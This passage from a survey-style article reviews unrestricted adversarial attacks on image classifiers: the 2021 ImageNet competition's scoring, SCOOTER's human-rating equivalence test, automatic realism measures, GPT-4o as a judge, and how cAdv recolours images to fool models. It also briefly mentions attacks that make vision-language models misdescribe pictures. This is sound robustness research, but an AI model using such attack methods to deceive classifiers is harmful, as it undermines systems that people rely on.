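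The contest's web page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists warm-up results for the 80% of images on which each classifier was most confident. An undefended ResNet correctly classified every ordinary picture, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of the images from the two pixel-based attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on every attack. The organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were checking this entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest. A July 2024 copy of the page on the software index Ecosyste.ms shows the same status and a last change in September 2020. The full contest, in which attackers could submit anything, apparently never took place.

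### An ImageNet competition with human judges

A later competition did reach its final stage. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. The organisers picked 15 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using only those that the attacked models classified correctly. The teams did not know which models these were.

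In the first two stages, a formula scored the altered images:

$$100 \times S_{\text{success}} \times S_{\text{FID}} \times S_{\text{LPIPS}}$$

$S_{\text{success}}$ is the share of images that the model misclassified. $S_{\text{FID}}$ falls from 1 to 0 as the FID between the altered images and the originals rises from 0 to 200. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how different two pictures look, and $S_{\text{LPIPS}}$ falls from 1 to 0 as this difference rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The organisers added LPIPS so that teams could not submit unrelated pictures from the internet that the models misclassified.

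For the final, the organisers ran the best teams' programs on 5,000 photographs that the teams had never seen. Five people compared each successful attack with its original. An image scored nothing if the majority thought its meaning had changed. Otherwise it scored its average quality rating divided by five, so a perfect attack would have earned 5,000 points. (The written scale makes 1 the best quality and 5 the worst, so the organisers presumably reversed it before adding up.)

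| Team | Success, second stage | Formula's score, second stage | Human score, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

Even the winner, AdvRandom, earned only 44% of the possible points. Advers fooled the model on 95.5% of the final images but came fourth, while AdvRandom's success rate, inferred from its own figures, was about 78%. AdvRandom's successful images averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality, compared with 1.9 for Advers, counting images whose meaning had changed as zero. GoodAdv ranked fourth of these five by the formula but second in the final, where people judged the images, though the two stages used different photographs.

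Although the competition was for unrestricted attacks, at least three of the top five teams limited how far each pixel could change. AdvRandom tried limits from 4/255 to 64/255 and kept the smallest one that fooled a set of test models. Advers tried several kinds of attack and chose pixel changes of up to 32/255 because they scored better under the formula. The LPIPS term partly explains this, since an image with an LPIPS of 0.45 loses 29% of its score no matter how clearly it still shows the right object. This scoring discourages changes such as fog or new hair colours.

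### SCOOTER's definition and its raters

In SCOOTER (2025), Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions. The model must classify the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. The attack must not set an explicit limit on the change in pixel values, so the winning entry in the 2021 competition does not qualify. People must find the attack's images as real as unaltered photographs, within a stated tolerance.

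The last condition is stricter than the usual requirement that an image keep its meaning. A portrait with obviously artificial blue hair fails it, even though everyone recognises the person. Many attackers would not care whether an image looks artificial, as Gilmer and colleagues' example of the illegal boxing stream shows.

The condition is looser in one respect, because SCOOTER's raters see each image without the original. An attack could pass by producing a natural photograph of something else, since judging an image realistic doesn't confirm its label. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble their sources.

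*How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) described an early design with a slider from −100 to +100 and at least 600 raters per attack. The finished version has a five-step scale, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and needs 50 raters per attack. In total, 346 people took part, with between 50 and 74 for each of six attacks. They first had to pass a colour vision test and then pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The instructions defined modifications to include filters, odd colours and unusually sharp edges. Each person then rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, mixed with six attention checks.

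All six attacks had full access to a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. They started from 2,966 photographs, about three per class, that this model classified correctly with high confidence. These photographs are probably harder to attack than average, which would lower the success rates.

### Why "no significant difference" proves nothing

Suppose ten people give real photographs an average rating of 0.9 and altered ones 0.4. With so few raters, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.1 and 1.1. Since this range includes zero, a statistical test finds no significant difference. But the data are also consistent with a gap of a whole point, so the test doesn't show that people cannot tell the images apart. Smaller studies are more likely to miss a real difference in this way.

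An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let $d$ be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones. SCOOTER starts from the assumption that the two differ by more than 0.2 points and requires the data to reject both halves of it:

$$d < -0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad d > 0.2$$

An attack passes only if both tests give a p-value below 0.05, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval for $d$ to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The ten-person study would fail, and only a larger study that found a small difference could pass.

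Fazlija and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.2 by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 raters from each of their first three experiments. The groups' average ratings of real photographs stayed within 0.2 points of the overall average. This method somewhat understates the natural variation, because groups of 50 drawn from 61 to 74 people share most of their members. For the first attack, the simulated averages had a standard deviation of 0.036, which corresponds to about 0.06 for new groups of 50. The understatement hardly matters because the measured gaps are so large.

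### Six attacks that people noticed

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture at random until the classifier misclassifies it. NCF (Natural Color Fool) divides the picture into regions and recolours each one with colours typical of that kind of object. cAdv uses a network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The other three are the diffusion attacks DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA.

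| Attack | Success against the robust ResNet-50 | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.13% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing the test does not by itself prove a difference, since a small study can fail too. But the p-value for the upper limit was 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would find very strong evidence of a gap above 0.2. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the tolerance.

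The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is a better guide than the rating of the altered images alone. People who had been looking at AdvPP's or ACA's images also gave lower ratings to real photographs and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19, evidently because they had become less sure what a real photograph looks like. SemAdv's images were rated slightly higher than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap.

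NCF fooled the model most often, but its changes were also the easiest for people to notice. It often covered the whole picture in strong, unnatural colours. AdvPP made subtler changes, mainly sharper edges and slightly deformed backgrounds, but it rarely fooled the model. This comparison is flawed because people rated only the images that fooled the model. These came from about 2,735 of the photographs for NCF but only 241 for AdvPP, and those 241 may have been the ones that needed the least change. If AdvPP had to fool the model as often as NCF does, its images might look much worse.

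Attack success also depends on which model is attacked. Training a model against small pixel changes gave it little protection against new colours. When Fazlija and colleagues showed NCF's successful images, which were made to fool the robust model, to an ordinary ResNet-50, it classified 65.6% of them correctly. The comparison therefore favours the ordinary model, but it shows that a "robust" model can still fail on images that an undefended one gets right. With ACA's images, the ordinary model classified only 26.6% correctly.

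Fazlija and colleagues also checked whether images that fool more models are easier for people to spot. They counted how many of four other classifiers each image fooled and compared this count with the image's human rating. The correlations were weak, between −0.16 and 0.08.

A seventh study tested GA-DMI-FSA, an unrestricted version of the attack that won the 2021 competition. It was designed to transfer between models and had no access to the robust ResNet-50. Only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled that model. People rated these images −0.518 on average, against 0.487 for real ones, so this attack also failed the equivalence test.

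### Automatic measures of realism

SCOOTER costs about £215 per attack, so researchers often rely on automatic measures instead. The best known is the Fréchet distance. A neural network turns every picture into a list of features. The measure then summarises each collection by its average features $m$ and by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. For a real collection $r$ and an altered collection $a$, the distance is

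$$\|m_r - m_a\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_a - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_a)^{1/2}\big)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is zero when both collections have the same average and covariance. FID is the version that uses features from the Inception network, and the quality figures for AMT-GAN and SemDiff are FID scores. Fazlija and colleagues used features from a newer network, DINOv2.

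They also calculated seven other measures, ranked the attacks on each and awarded points for the rankings. The table adds the approximate number of successful images, which follows from the success rates:

| Attack | Successful images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) | Total points (higher is better) | Gap in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 31 | 2.72 |
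| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 21 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 11 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 19 | 2.59 |
| SemAdv | 421 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 21 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 17 | 1.11 |

NCF scored far higher than the other attacks on the automatic measures, though people found its images the least convincing. AdvPP, which people rated best, scored second to last. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot rely on such measures alone.

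Part of the disagreement probably comes from the number of images. Except for cAdv, the Fréchet distance in the table rises as the number of images falls. A covariance matrix estimated from 241 pictures is unreliable, and errors in it tend to increase the distance. Those 241 pictures also cover fewer of the 1,000 classes than the real collection does. Two of the other measures, recall and coverage, directly increase as a collection covers more of the real one. An attack that succeeds more often therefore gets a better realism score, even if its images look no more realistic. The kernel distance compares the same features without a covariance matrix and is less sensitive to sample size. Its ranking was much closer to the human ratings, with SemAdv first and AdvPP second, although it still placed NCF ahead of ACA.

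Measures that compare each altered picture with its own original avoid the sample-size problem, but they did not predict human ratings well either. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including LPIPS. TOPIQ, a measure of image quality, did best overall, but its correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and close to zero for cAdv and AdvPP.

### Language models as judges

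Fazlija and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, nearly the same instructions as the human raters. Rating 2,966 images would cost about $4.90. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of real photographs as real. It gave a negative rating to 94.7% of NCF's images, 90.2% of cAdv's, 89.1% of SemAdv's and 88.7% of DiffAttack's, but only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. It rated AdvPP's images as real more often than not, with an average score of +0.50, while people gave them an average of −0.52. GPT-4o can therefore reject crude attacks cheaply, but a positive rating from it does not show that an image would fool people.

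GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, but the published evidence about them is less direct. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) tests small pixel changes meant to stop others from training on a picture. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) rated 60 altered examples, each a picture with its text. The paper reports only the average over all six raters, so it is unclear whether the models agreed with the people. The changes also stayed within 8/255, whereas SCOOTER's attacks had no such limit.

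The choice of judge can change an attack's success rate even when the images stay the same. In *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the attacks try to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. A language model acts as the judge, scoring the description's similarity to that of the target picture from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as success. Two judges, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, scored the same descriptions. A new way of starting the attack raised the average score by the same amount under both. But the success rate rose less under the more lenient judge, which had already counted most of the older attack's results as successes.

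### A three-second test of recoloured pictures

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), who introduced cAdv in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, found instead that people could barely distinguish its images from real ones.

cAdv removes the colour from a photograph and has a pretrained colouring network put new colours in. The network accepts hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen positions. The attack adjusts the hints $h$ and their positions $M$ until the coloured picture fools the classifier:

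$$\min_{h,\, M}\; L\big(C(P(x_{\text{grey}}, h, M)),\, y_t\big)$$

$P$ is the colouring network, which stays fixed, and $y_t$ is the class the attacker chose. The starting hints come from the original photograph, in regions where the network is confident about the colour, such as a grey road. This leaves the attack freer to recolour things that come in many colours, such as umbrellas. When Bhattad and colleagues instead changed the colouring network's weights and gave no hints, the results looked unnatural. In one, a grey road turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it as a tench, a kind of fish.

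Against an ordinary ResNet-50, cAdv reached its target class on about 99.8% of the images. In the realism test, 598 workers saw an altered and an unaltered picture together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. If they could not tell the difference, they would choose the altered picture half the time. They chose cAdv's pictures 47.3% and 47.6% of the time under its two most natural settings. They chose pictures with strong pixel noise only 33.2% of the time, which shows that the test could detect crude changes.

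Several differences could explain why SCOOTER's raters gave cAdv a score of −1.674. SCOOTER attacked an adversarially trained model, which may have required stronger colours. Its raters had no time limit and spent an average of about six seconds on each image. They had also just read instructions that described odd colouring as a sign of modification. Bhattad and colleagues' workers chose the more realistic of two pictures, and after three seconds a plausible recolouring may well look as good as the original.

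The way the pictures were paired may also have pulled the result towards 50%. Workers chose altered pictures of mergansers (a kind of duck) 65% of the time and altered pictures of photocopiers only 30% of the time. When the alteration was almost invisible pixel noise, the rates were 75% and 27%. The subject should hardly have mattered if both pictures in a pair had shown the same scene. But the 200 altered pictures and their originals formed 600 different pairs, so many pairs apparently mixed scenes. In a mixed pair, a worker who prefers one subject to the other gives an answer that has little to do with the attack.

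Even so, 47.3% probably does differ from 50%. Each attack had at least 6,000 answers, so the standard error is about 0.65 percentage points if the answers are independent, and the shortfall is about four times that. "Nearly indistinguishable" is a fair description of the result under these conditions, but the result doesn't prove equivalence, because Bhattad and colleagues didn't set in advance how small a difference would count as equivalent.

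When a test asks for a yes-or-no answer, the share of attacked images that people catch is useful only next to the share of clean images they wrongly flag, as with the radiologists who looked for fake mammograms. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people labelled 25 clean and 25 attacked images. They caught 42% of the attacked images at a pixel budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. In a second test, each person saw 40 attacked images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the four attacks' detection rates must average 50%, so the test can rank attacks but cannot show that any of them is hard to see.

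### Testing an image translator

None of SCOOTER's six main attacks is a cycle-consistent translator, so its results do not show how people would rate adversarial fog or make-up from a CycleGAN. Using its method to find out would require two changes. Raters who compare generated fog with clear photographs might give it a lower rating just because it is fog, so the unaltered half of the images should be real photographs of fog. Raters would also need to answer a question about content, such as whether they can still see the stop sign or which way the road turns. Machiraju and Balasubramanian asked people only about realism in their fog study, while Kakizaki and Yoshida asked only about content in their face study.
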